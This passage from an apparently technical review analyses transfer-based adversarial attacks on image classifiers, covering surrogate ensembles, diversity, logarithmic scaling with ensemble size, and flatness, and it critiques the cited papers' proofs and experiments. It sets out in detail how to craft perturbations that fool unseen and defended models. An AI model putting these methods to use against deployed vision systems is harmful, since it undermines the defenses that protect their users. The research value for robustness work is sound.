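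Squared loss also penalizes correct predictions that overshoot the label. When the true label is 1, a model that outputs 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a model that outputs −1, although the first model is right. If outputs have no upper limit, some of the variance may come from models that are correct and very confident.

### An experiment with 54 models

Yao and colleagues tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They used three fully connected and three convolutional networks of increasing depth, and trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This produced 54 models per dataset. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18.

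In one experiment, they ran a momentum attack for 20 steps and recorded the success rate, the squared loss and the variance after each step. The success rate and the loss rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance was about a tenth of the loss, and it followed no single pattern:

- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it rose at first and then fell.
- On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for the fully connected networks.
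- For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it fell under weak weight decay and rose under stronger weight decay.

Yao and colleagues compare the rise and fall to a bell-shaped curve that other researchers have found for the variance of trained networks as they get wider. A simpler explanation is possible. If each model outputs 1 or −1, the variance grows until the attack has fooled half of them, then shrinks. The experiments used raw scores, which aren't limited to two values, so this explanation may not fit exactly.

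In another experiment, the ensemble grew step by step to 18 models. The success rate rose with ensemble size on every dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both parts of the loss, vulnerability and variance, rose too. On CIFAR-10 the variance sometimes fell, but it was only about a hundredth of the vulnerability term, so the fall had little effect.

These results show how large the formula's two parts are, but they can't confirm the formula itself, which holds for any set of numbers. The sizes don't support the advice about diversity. Doubling the variance while the rest stays the same raises the loss by 10% if variance is a tenth of the loss, and by 1% if it is a hundredth.

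The experiments also don't isolate the effect of diversity. Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards, so the later ensembles were larger, more varied and more like the ResNet-18 target, which is also convolutional. Any of these differences could have raised the success rate. A cleaner test would compare ensembles of the same size. The 54 models can form more than 300,000 different sets of four. Among sets whose attacks fool their own members equally well, one could check whether attacks from those with more variance transfer better.

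### Four meanings of diversity

Researchers use "diversity" for at least four properties of a set of models:

- **Architecture:** the models have different designs, such as convolutional networks and transformers.
- **Output variance:** the models give different outputs for the same adversarial example.
- **Gradient direction:** the models' losses rise fastest in different directions.
- **Independence of parameters:** knowing one model's parameters doesn't help to predict another's. The Hellinger integral H in Yao and colleagues' bound measures how far a set of surrogates departs from this.

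Yao and colleagues suggest that models with very different outputs probably also have different gradients, and leave the connection to future work. This connection can easily fail. The linear classifiers A and B from the first example both give the input (1, 1) a score of 0.5, so their output variance is zero, but their gradients are 63 degrees apart. A copy of A with a different constant would have a different score but a gradient in the same direction.

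Independence can even conflict with the other three. Suppose a population has two equally common kinds of model, and an attacker wants two surrogates. If the attacker takes one of each, the second choice depends entirely on the first, and H is 2 (for α = 2). If the attacker picks one at random and copies it, H is also 2. The first pair represents the population perfectly and the second only half of it, but the bound's dependence term is the same for both. Picking surrogates because they differ is a form of dependence, so the bound cannot justify doing so.

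Gradient direction is the meaning behind most of the disagreement among designers of attacks. Low similarity between surrogates' gradients can have two causes with opposite effects on transfer. Suppose that each surrogate's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that the target shares and a part that it doesn't. Let c be the length of the shared part, and let r be the cosine between the unshared parts of any two surrogates. The similarity between two surrogates is then c² + (1 − c²)r. With four surrogates, the cosine between their average gradient and the shared direction is

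c / √(c² + (1 − c²)(1 + 3r)/4).

| Shared part, c | Similarity of unshared parts, r | Similarity between surrogates | Alignment of the average with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Between the first and second rows, the surrogates lose quirks they shared with each other but not with the target, and the attack improves. Between the second and third rows, they lose what they shared with the target, and the attack gets much worse. An attacker who measures only the similarity between surrogates sees it fall both times. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar trade-off for painted objects meant to fool object detectors, where surrogates with very similar gradients add little variety and surrogates with very different ones work against each other.

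### Making more varied models

Researchers have reported better transfer both from methods meant to increase diversity and from methods that reduce differences between gradients. Yao and colleagues call this "a significant and intriguing disagreement". They argue that the two groups of methods target different parts of their formula, the first raising diversity and the second raising vulnerability. But the formula concerns outputs across a population, while the second group works on the gradients of a few surrogates. It is more useful to distinguish methods that change the surrogates from methods that change only how the attack uses them.

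Ghost Networks, which performed poorly in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, changes the surrogates. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) wanted the benefits of a large ensemble without training one. Their attack uses a new random variant of a single trained network at each step, so ten steps with ten variants take no more computation than ten steps with the original.

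A single variant makes a poor surrogate. With momentum and a budget of 8 levels per pixel value, examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other networks 29.4% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for examples crafted on one fixed variant. Using a new variant at each of the ten attack steps raised the rate to 39.4%, so the benefit of variety outweighed the damage to each network.

Li and colleagues then compared variants with separately trained networks, averaging results over nine test networks. An ensemble of three trained networks reached 46.8%. With the same amount of computation, thirty variants of one network, three at each step, reached 52.5%. Spreading thirty variants over all three networks was only slightly better, at 54.3%. The result for variants of one network is hard to reconcile with an emphasis on independent parameters, since those variants all share the same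 trained weights. The changing variants may also help by keeping the attack from fitting any one network too closely.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark probably understates how well Ghost Networks works. It lists Ghost Networks among attacks that used four convolutional surrogates, but Ghost Networks fooled three of those four only 52% to 77% of the time, while plain averaging fooled all four almost every time. This suggests that Ghost Networks used only ResNet-50. If so, the fair comparison is with the ordinary momentum attack on ResNet-50. Ghost Networks did much better than that attack on VGG-16 (77.4% against 57.9%) and slightly better on ViT.

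Bayesian surrogates extend the same idea. The More Bayesian Attack, which fine-tunes a surrogate, fits a distribution around it, and draws models from that distribution, had the best average in the benchmark's ensemble category. But the fine-tuning may also improve the surrogate itself, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang and colleagues (2024) also argue for diversity but do not change the surrogates. Their attack preserves the existing differences between the models by crafting perturbations on individual surrogates in turn, instead of on an average of all of them, and learning how much weight to give each one.

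### Steadying the attack

The opposing group starts from the observation that surrogates' gradients point in very different directions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, argue that these differences steer an averaged attack toward examples that overfit the ensemble. Their method, SVRE, adapts a technique for training models. Before each real step, it makes a trial copy of the current picture x and moves the copy through a series of small steps. At each small step it picks one surrogate k at random and computes

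gradient of k at the trial copy − gradient of k at x + average gradient at x.

SVRE leaves the surrogates and the differences between their gradients unchanged. It isn't clear that the method reduces variance in the usual sense. In training, variance reduction removes the noise that comes from using a few random examples at a time. A plain ensemble attack has no such noise because it uses every surrogate at every step. SVRE adds noise by choosing surrogates at random, then cancels most of it.

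The method of Xiong and colleagues takes the average gradient and adds the change in a surrogate's gradient between the current picture and a trial copy. With three surrogates, the copy takes twelve small steps, enough to reach the edge of the perturbation budget before the real picture changes. The update to the real picture therefore depends on gradients computed far ahead of it. This may be the main reason for the improvement, although Xiong and colleagues attribute it to the reduced variance.

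They held out each of four ImageNet networks in turn and attacked the other three. SVRE raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 79.0% without momentum and from 84.1% to 93.6% with it. With four surrogates, SVRE needs nine times as many gradient calculations as plain averaging. To check whether the extra computation explained the improvement, they gave the plain attack more steps, and its success against unseen models fell. Extra steps therefore don't explain the improvement, but looking ahead still might.

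Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treat the surrogates unequally. Their method, AdaEA, has two parts:

- **Weights:** The attack takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures how much it raises the other surrogates' losses. Surrogates whose steps transfer well get more weight.
- **A filter:** At each position in the picture, the attack compares the surrogates' gradients across the three color channels. If they point in strongly opposing directions on average, it leaves that position unchanged for the step.

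With two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates on CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an average success rate of 27.3%. AdaEA's weights alone raised it to 39.8%, its filter alone to 42.4%, and both together to 44.8%. AdaEA doesn't alter any model either, but its weights change how much each model influences the attack. A stronger weighting improved transfer to transformers and reduced transfer to convolutional networks, so part of the method is choosing surrogates during the attack.

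Later comparisons are less favorable to both methods. Chen and colleagues found that SVRE raised the average on ImageNet by only 0.01 percentage points, but they gave its trial copy four small steps, and Xiong and colleagues' rule prescribes 16 for four surrogates. Wang and colleagues benchmarked the methods under the same settings. The rates below are averages over the benchmark's four transformer targets, none of which was a surrogate.

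| Attack | What it changes | Success rate on transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing | 54.4% |
| SVRE | The path of the attack | 54.2% |
| AdaEA | The weights and pixels it uses | 54.1% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | The order and weights of the surrogates | 55.3% |
| More Bayesian Attack | The surrogates themselves | 71.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods with adaptive weights or adjusted gradients outperform plain averaging, but their own figures hardly support that. Only the method that attacks different models has a clear advantage here. All four listed surrogates are convolutional, though, so SVRE and AdaEA may have had less conflict between gradients to resolve.

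### Mixing architectures

Chen and colleagues found that models with more similar architectures have more similar gradients. Mixing convolutional networks with transformers therefore increases diversity in two of the four senses and creates more of the conflict that AdaEA is meant to reduce. Chen and colleagues tested several such mixtures on CIFAR-10.

When the number of surrogates was fixed, mixing architectures brought no general benefit. With plain averaging, attacks built on three transformers fooled convolutional targets 36.7% of the time and transformer targets 69.8% of the time. Both mixed sets had lower rates, at 26.5% and 12.5% for two convolutional networks and one transformer, and 15.4% and 30.2% for one convolutional network and two transformers. The sets also differed in which particular models they used, so some of the gap may come from weak surrogates. Some surrogates were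 also smaller versions of the targets, such as Swin-T, which fooled Swin-S almost every time.

A more direct comparison starts with three surrogates of one kind and adds one of the other.

| Surrogates | Plain averaging: convolutional targets | Plain averaging: transformer targets | AdaEA: convolutional targets | AdaEA: transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 50.9% | 10.8% | 56.8% | 13.6% |
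| The same three and ViT-T | 57.3% | 22.5% | 63.8% | 30.6% |
| Three transformers | 36.7% | 69.8% | 36.5% | 72.7% |
| The same three and ResNet-18 | 43.8% | 54.5% | 49.7% | 72.8% |

Adding a small transformer, ViT-T, to the convolutional networks helped against every kind of target, even convolutional ones, which ViT-T doesn't resemble. A fourth convolutional network might have helped as much, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

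Under plain averaging, adding a ResNet-18 to the transformer surrogates improved transfer to convolutional targets by 7 percentage points but reduced transfer to transformer targets by 15. Under AdaEA, the same addition improved transfer to convolutional targets by 13 points without reducing transfer to transformers.

Both sides of the disagreement are needed to explain this result. The extra architecture supplied information about targets that the transformers represented poorly, but its gradients interfered with theirs until AdaEA gave the surrogates different weights and skipped the pixels on which they conflicted. AdaEA made almost no difference to the three transformers on their own, whose gradients conflicted less. The evidence comes from one dataset of small images and from the researchers who designed the method, but it fits the calculation with shared and unshared gradients. A different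 surrogate is worth adding only if it shares something with the target that the others lack.

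## How much does each additional surrogate model add?

Most of the ensembles described so far have three or four members, and the largest has 18. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used ensembles of up to 64 models. (These are not the Liu and Chen who introduced ensemble attacks in 2016.) Language models improve predictably with more training data, and the 2024 team wanted to know whether attacks improve in a similar way with more surrogates.

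### The logarithmic rule

Liu and colleagues built ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 surrogates, picked at random from a pool of 64 ImageNet classifiers. The pool covered 26 families, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers. They crafted targeted examples from 100 photographs, with cat, car, ship, deer and bird as the target classes, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The seven target models included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks, whose designs were not in the pool.

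The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the number of surrogates, T, doubled. They summarize this as

ASR = α log T + C.

If the logarithm has base 2, C is the success rate with a single surrogate and α is the gain from each doubling of the number of surrogates. The reported improvement on ordinary classifiers is more than 30%. If that means 30 percentage points between one surrogate and 64, which is six doublings, then α is about 5 points. Each additional surrogate therefore adds much less when the attacker already has many.

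| Surrogates before | Surrogates after | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 18 | 19 | 0.4 points |
| 63 | 64 | 0.1 points |

Every surrogate needs its own gradient at every step, so the 64th adds as much computation as the second, even though it improves transfer less.

According to Liu and colleagues, C varies with the attack's settings, the models and the target class, while for a given target class α depends only on the target model's architecture. The evidence for the claim about α is limited, because seven target models allow few comparisons within one architecture.

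The attack method also matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues' main attack combines random changes to the picture's frequency content with the common-weakness attack, which searches for perturbations that work against all the surrogates at once. When they replaced the frequency changes with ordinary momentum, the success rate on a Swin network fell from 65% to 44% for "car" and from 62% to 36% for "ship". On a ConvNeXt network it fell by only 6 and 9 points. At 5 points per doubling, the drop on Swin is as large as the gain from doubling the number of surrogates four or five times. This weakens the case for their advice to concentrate on large-scale experiments instead of intricate algorithms for a few surrogates.

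Results varied widely for small ensembles, as expected when a single random surrogate might be an old AlexNet or a large transformer. Liu and colleagues describe their rule as a statistical result. The variation must shrink as ensembles approach the size of the pool, regardless of how well attacks transfer, because the ensembles share more members. Two random ensembles of 32 from a pool of 64 share 16 members on average, and only one ensemble of 64 is possible. The experiment therefore can't measure how much the result would change with a different 64 models. An earlier version of the paper lists eight RegNets, seven VGGs and six EfficientNets in the pool, so a pool with fewer models from the same families might give a different slope.

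Using 100 photographs adds more uncertainty, since a success rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 10 points. Comparisons between ensemble sizes are more reliable than this margin suggests because every ensemble attacks the same photographs, but the data are still too imprecise to tell whether the line is exactly straight.

### Where more surrogates help and where they don't

In smaller experiments, including Yao and colleagues' with up to 18 models, extra surrogates mostly helped. Chen and colleagues found that four surrogates improved the average success rate on CIFAR-10 by around 20% over two. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), going from three surrogates to four raised the average over eight ImageNet targets from 40.6% to 45.2%. The gain was 2 points on a classifier that adds random noise to its inputs and more than 7 points on one that removes noise first. Under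 the logarithmic rule, the average gain of 4.6 points corresponds to 11 points per doubling, about twice the rough figure for Liu and colleagues' classifiers. The studies use different targets, budgets and attack methods, so there is no reason to expect the same slope in each.

Liu and colleagues found that attacks on multimodal systems, which take both pictures and text, also succeeded more often with larger ensembles. But *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found that a newer method with one surrogate outperformed an older method with three.

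The evidence on defended classifiers is mixed, and both sides of it come from Liu and colleagues, who posted three versions of their paper between November 2024 and June 2025. An earlier version tested nine adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened models. The success rate stayed the same at every ensemble size, even though the test used an easier standard, counting any change of label as a success, and the pool of surrogates included two adversarially trained models. Liu and colleagues concluded that the rule holds only if the surrogates and the target come from similar distributions.

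The later version reports a clear logarithmic trend on six other defended classifiers. Two use adversarial training methods from 2016 and 2017. The other four process the picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or with DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. Large ensembles raised the success rate by more than 70% against a trained denoiser, more than 30% against DiffPure and more than 20% against the adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues now say the rule holds generally across defenses.

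Their own earlier result contradicts that. A possible explanation is that a denoiser or a JPEG filter processes the input but still passes it to an ordinary classifier. A perturbation that survives the processing can still exploit the weaknesses it was built for, and a large ensemble may produce perturbations that survive more often. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and the gains against it were smaller or absent. Gupta and colleagues' ten near-identical networks are a different kind of counterexample, because extra surrogates added nothing.

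### Why the line must bend

The success rate can't keep rising by a fixed amount with every doubling of the number of surrogate models, because it can't exceed 100%. The gains may start to shrink well before the rate reaches 100%, because some images may have no perturbation within the budget that makes the target model give the chosen label.

The number of successes can rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, over a limited range, if pictures differ widely in difficulty. Suppose each picture needs some minimum number of surrogates before its adversarial version fools the target. If as many pictures need between 2 and 4 surrogates as need between 4 and 8, or between 32 and 64, each doubling adds the same number of successes. The gains shrink once few pictures remain that don't yet fool the target.

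An S-shaped curve can also look straight in the middle. Suppose the success rate starts at 10% with one surrogate, and each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.6. The rates at the seven ensemble sizes are then 10%, 15%, 22%, 31%, 42%, 54% and 65%. The best straight line fits every rate to within 4 percentage points, a difference that would be hard to detect with 100 photographs. But at 2,048 surrogates, the line predicts 109%, while the curve gives 95%. The rule is therefore a reasonable summary of results up to 64 surrogates but a poor basis for predictions far beyond that.

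Liu and colleagues also measured the target models' loss, which a targeted attack tries to lower. Their plot fits straight lines to the loss with the number of surrogates on a logarithmic axis, so the loss falls by a fixed amount each time that number doubles. This doesn't support their statement that the loss falls exponentially as surrogates are added, which would be far faster. With 64 surrogates, about 0.1% of the single-surrogate loss would remain if each added surrogate lowered the loss by 10%, whereas 40% would remain if each doubling removed 10% of the single-surrogate loss. The number of surrogates needed for each further fixed drop in loss does grow exponentially.

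### What the convergence theorem predicts

Liu and colleagues motivate their experiments with a theorem about very large ensembles. Let L(x) be the population risk for a targeted loss, so lower is better for the attacker. Let x\* again be the ideal picture, which now has the lowest L, and let x̂ be the picture with the lowest average loss over T surrogates. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population and x̂ approaches x\* as T grows, then in the limit:

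- the distance between x̂ and x\* shrinks in proportion to 1/√T;
- the excess loss, L(x̂) − L(x\*), shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

The excess loss is the targeted version of Yao and colleagues' transferability error. Their bound falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√T, but holds for any finite number of surrogates.

An example with a single adjustable value x shows where the two rates come from. Suppose surrogate i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)², which is lowest at aᵢ, and that the values of aᵢ across the population average 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The ideal choice is x\* = 0, but the attacker sees only the surrogates and chooses the average of their aᵢ. With four surrogates, that average is typically about 2 away from the ideal, and the average excess loss is 2. With 16 surrogates, the distance is about 1 and the average excess loss is 0.5. Quadrupling the ensemble halves the distance, and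 it cuts the excess loss to a quarter because the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the distance.

The general proof does the same for D adjustable values. At x\*, the population's average gradient is zero, but the surrogates' average gradient is slightly off, by an amount proportional to 1/√T. The attacker moves away from x\* until the curvature of the loss cancels this error. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at x\* (the Hessian) and V is the covariance matrix of the models' gradients there, the average excess loss is approximately

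trace(H⁻¹V) / (2T).

Most attackers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of a label's probability. Liu and colleagues state that V equals H for this loss, which makes the trace D and the excess loss D/(2T).

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, so the formula predicts an average excess loss of 1,176 with 64 surrogates. A classifier that spread its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes would have a loss of about 6.9, and the prediction doesn't fall below 6.9 until there are about 10,900 surrogates. The prediction of 1,176 doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes a limit, but it shows that 64 surrogates would be far too few for the formula to apply.

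The step from V to H also needs a justification that the paper doesn't give. Statisticians use the same identity when they fit a probability model to data, where it holds if the model gives the data their true probabilities. Here the "data" are classifiers, and the probability in the loss is the one a classifier gives to the target label, not the probability of drawing that classifier. If q is the target label's probability and x has one dimension, the correct relation is

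H = V − average of (q″/q),

where q″ is the second derivative of q. Nothing makes the last term zero in general. A population of identical models shows this clearly. At an optimum inside the budget, every model's gradient is zero, so V is zero, while H can be positive. One surrogate is then enough to find the ideal picture, but D/(2T) predicts a large excess loss.

The perturbation budget creates another difficulty. The proof sets the gradient to zero at both x\* and x̂, which is justified only if they lie inside the budget, and attackers usually want to go further than the budget allows. In the one-value example, suppose the aᵢ average 20 instead of 0 and the attacker may choose only values between −8 and 8. The ideal choice is 8, where the gradient is far from zero. Almost any surrogate used alone also leads the attacker to 8, so the error is nearly always zero and a 1/√T rate is meaningless.

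For a pixel at the edge of its allowed range, the attacker only has to get the direction right. Suppose the surrogates' gradients at that pixel are independent and normally distributed, with a mean equal to a tenth of their standard deviation. An attack that follows the average of these gradients then moves the pixel the wrong way 46% of the time with one surrogate, 21% with 64 and less than 0.1% with 1,000. This error rate eventually falls exponentially, faster than the theorem's rates, but it falls slowly over the ensemble sizes that attackers use. In a real picture, some pixels probably end at the edge of their range and others inside it, so neither calculation covers the whole attack.

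The proof also divides by the curvature of the surrogates' average loss, so that loss must curve in every direction. In a ReLU network, the scores for 1,000 classes are linear around a typical picture, so the cross-entropy loss can curve in at most 999 directions. Sixty-four such networks could cover at most 63,936 of the 150,528 input directions, and covering them all would take at least 151 networks. This limit applies to only part of the pool of 64, because transformers and some newer convolutional networks use smoother components.

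The surrogates also aren't independent draws from a population that includes the targets. Nearly all were trained on ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues chose the target models for their different architectures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't strictly meet the assumption, and describe the theorem as a sign of convergence that isn't directly related to the measured results.

The two curves also have different shapes. Under a 1/T law, each doubling halves the remaining excess loss, so the first doubling would bring about half of the total improvement between one surrogate and 64. Under the logarithmic rule, all six doublings bring equal improvement, so the first brings a sixth. The theorem gives a reason to expect improvement with more surrogates, but the logarithmic rule has been observed and not derived.

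### When averaged gradients cancel

The theorem also assumes that the attack finds x̂. Liu and colleagues suspect that this gets harder as the ensemble grows. They ran an ordinary momentum attack for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 surrogates and measured the size of the average gradient. It shrank as they added models, and they report that it eventually approached zero and the attack stalled. They call this *gradient conflict*. They conjecture that the gradients of normally trained models point in largely random directions and therefore cancel when averaged.

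Some cancellation between surrogate gradients helps the attacker. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each surrogate's gradient has length 1 and shares a part of length 0.1 with the target, and that the rest is unrelated across surrogates. Averaging the gradients preserves the shared part and shrinks the rest.

| Surrogates | Length of the average gradient | Alignment with the shared direction |
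|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The average gradient loses most of its length, but its direction improves sixfold. This needn't slow the attack, since the momentum method rescales every gradient before using it. *SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that rate image quality, relies on the improved direction. It tries to remove the noise in each model's gradient by averaging gradients over several models and over random noise added to the image. Its error bound contains a constant for the gap between the source models and the target, and averaging over more source models of the same kind can't be expected to remove it.

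A gradient near zero can have other causes. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy loss, a surrogate that already gives the chosen label with near certainty has almost no gradient, so the average gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. The average is also zero at any minimum inside the budget, including the ideal one that the theorem assumes. A small gradient alone therefore doesn't show whether the attack has found a good compromise between the surrogates or is stuck at a bad point.

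Cancellation does harm when surrogates oppose one another along directions that matter for the target. This happened under plain averaging when Chen and colleagues added a ResNet-18 to three transformers. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute such conflicts to a difference they observed between convolutional networks and transformers. The two kinds of network attend to very different areas of an image, so an area that one neglects is likely to matter to the other. Their attack takes gradients separately from the areas each surrogate attends to and the areas it neglects, then merges them. On ImageNet it outperformed AdaEA by 15.0% on average and SMER, Tang and colleagues' method, by 9.6%.

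*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) instead uses singular value decomposition to find a common direction along which the surrogates' gradients are strongest overall. If all the gradients have the same length and every pair has the same positive cosine similarity, this is the direction of the plain average. The decomposition can therefore change the direction only when some surrogates agree more than others or have larger gradients. The method also adjusts the surrogates' weights during the attack. Liu and colleagues recommend SVRE or the common-weakness attack for large ensembles and report that both avoid the vanishing gradient.

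An attack can also benefit from many surrogates without averaging all of them at every step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* describes an attack that changes which surrogates it uses from step to step. When it used three of four available surrogates at each step, the average success rate was 45.2%, the same as with all four. With two at each step, the rate was 44.4%, and the attack took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4. An attack limited to the same three surrogates throughout reached only 40.6%. In these tests, the number of different surrogates used over the whole attack therefore mattered more than the number averaged at each step.

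How the attack weights the surrogates can matter as much as adding another. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) observed that many different weightings produced perturbations that fooled every surrogate but not necessarily an unseen model. They began with equal weights on an ensemble of 20, tested the result on the target, and then raised or lowered one surrogate's weight at a time, keeping the change that worked better. Targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers succeeded more than 90% of the time, with an average of about three tests per image. That is about one adjustment per image, since the first test uses equal weights and each adjustment takes two more. An attacker who can't test the target has to choose the weights without this feedback, and adding another surrogate doesn't provide it.

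## Do flat, smooth or simple surrogate models give attacks that transfer better?

An attacker who can't add surrogates can still choose better ones, or look for a better adversarial example on the ones they have. Researchers have recommended flatness, smoothness and simplicity. A surrogate is *flat* around an adversarial example if its loss changes little nearby. A model is *smooth* if its loss gradient changes slowly from one input to the next. The score of a linear classifier is perfectly smooth, because its gradient never changes, but it isn't flat anywhere. *Simplicity* usually means small weights or little overfitting to the training pictures.

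### Why a lower peak can be the better choice

Suppose an attack can move a picture only along one line, to a position x. The surrogate's loss has a sharp peak at x = 2, where it is 5 − 8(x − 2)², and a broad peak at x = 6, where it is 4 − 0.5(x − 6)². An attacker who looks only at the surrogate chooses the sharp peak, which is higher. If the target has the same curve shifted sideways, how well the attack works on it depends on the size of the shift.

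| Sideways shift of the target's curve | Target's loss at the surrogate's sharp peak | Target's loss at the surrogate's broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 4.68 | 3.98 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.88 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 3.76 |

The broad peak is better once the shift exceeds about 0.37. Flatness therefore makes an attack less sensitive to a mismatch between models, but the attacker has to accept a lower loss on the surrogate. It doesn't help if the target has no peak near x = 6. The example must also have a high loss, because the original picture is often one of the flattest places, with a confident model's loss close to zero in every direction around it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) calls keeping both properties "a significant challenge".

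The idea came from research on training, where networks whose loss changes little when their weights change often do better on new data. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that a bumpy loss surface harms transfer, and recommended averaging the gradient over nearby points. Two later attacks search directly for flat peaks in the loss. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) raises the lowest loss in a small neighborhood of the example. Penalizing gradient norm (PGN) rewards a high loss and penalizes large gradients at nearby points. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, found that it improved transfer but acknowledged that the link between flatness and transfer still lacked a theoretical analysis.

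Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, showed that the two attacks pursue nearly the same goal. Their own attack maximizes

average loss nearby − λ · standard deviation of the loss nearby,

using the least favorable points near each sample. With a single sample the standard deviation is zero, and if the search for the least favorable point covers the whole neighborhood, the result is RAP. Without that search, and in a very small neighborhood, the result is PGN. This is because a loss that is nearly linear over shifts of up to ξ per pixel value has a standard deviation of ξ/√3 times the length of its gradient, so penalizing one penalizes the other. The proof connects the attacks to each other. It doesn't connect flatness on a surrogate to success on a target.

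### Flat places that several surrogates share

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, tried to supply that connection for ensembles. (This is not the team behind AdaEA.) They define the loss so that a lower value is better for the attacker. For each model i, let pᵢ be the nearest input at which its loss Lᵢ reaches a minimum, and let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives there. The expected loss over unseen models is then approximately

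average of [Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½(x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ)].

There is no gradient term because the gradient is zero at a minimum, though that holds only if the minimum lies inside the perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues set Lᵢ(pᵢ) aside, on the grounds that a neural network's local minima are nearly as good as its best one. The results they cite for this concern the choice of a network's weights, not the choice of pixels. For the rest, they prove that

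average of (x − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x − pᵢ) ≤ (average size of Hᵢ) · (average squared distance from x to pᵢ).

An attacker should therefore look for a *common weakness*, a point that is close to a minimum of each surrogate's loss and where those losses are flat.

The inequality assumes that sharpness and distance are unrelated across models. If half the models have a curvature of 1 and a squared distance of 1, and the other half have 9 and 9, the left side is 41 and the right side is 25, so the inequality fails. If the sharp models are instead the close ones, the left side is 9 and the inequality holds. An attack tends to produce this second pairing on its surrogates, because missing a sharp minimum raises the loss more than missing a broad one by the same distance, but nothing ensures the same pairing on unseen models.

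The common-weakness attack repeats three moves:

1. It takes a small step that makes the attack weaker on the whole ensemble, so that the next steps have to repair a bad case nearby.
2. From there it takes a small step along each surrogate's gradient in turn, recomputing the gradient each time.
3. It returns to the starting picture and moves it in the overall direction of this trip.

Taking turns has an effect that averaging doesn't. Let two surrogates have gradients g₁ and g₂, and let each small step have size β. The attack computes the second gradient after the first step, so that gradient already reflects the change of position. Averaged over the two possible orders, the trip is approximately

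−β(g₁ + g₂) + (β²/2) · ∇(g₁ · g₂).

The first part is what plain averaging would do. The second pushes the picture toward places where the two gradients agree.

Chen and colleagues justify this push with a theorem that puts an upper bound on the average squared distance to the surrogates' minima. The bound is a negative multiple of the summed dot products of the surrogates' gradients. A squared distance can't be negative, so the theorem can apply only where those dot products add up to zero or less, such as a point where the gradients cancel. With two surrogates, the gradients at such a point are equal and opposite, so as the two minima move together, the dot product approaches zero but the cosine stays at −1. The tested attack rescales every gradient and, by their account, increases the cosine. The theorem therefore supports the version without rescaling better.

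In the main experiment, they used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks as surrogates to attack 31 models, including XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer. They also tested the attack's two components separately.

| Attack with momentum | Success rate on XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 19.8% |
| With the search for flatness | 26.9% |
| With surrogates taking turns | 71.0% |
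| With both | 71.7% |

Nearly all the improvement on this target came from using the surrogates in turn. The ensemble included a smaller model of the same family, XCiT-S12, and Chen and colleagues argue that the other surrogates outweighed it under plain averaging. The search for flatness helped more consistently across targets, including those unlike any surrogate. Using both methods doubled the computation, but the attack still beat its rivals with half as many steps. The experiment thus supports the view that flatness gives a modest, general benefit, but its largest gains came from preserving the influence of one relevant surrogate.

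### Flat on one model only

Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged the belief that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They limit D, the difference between the target's loss and the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, their bound is

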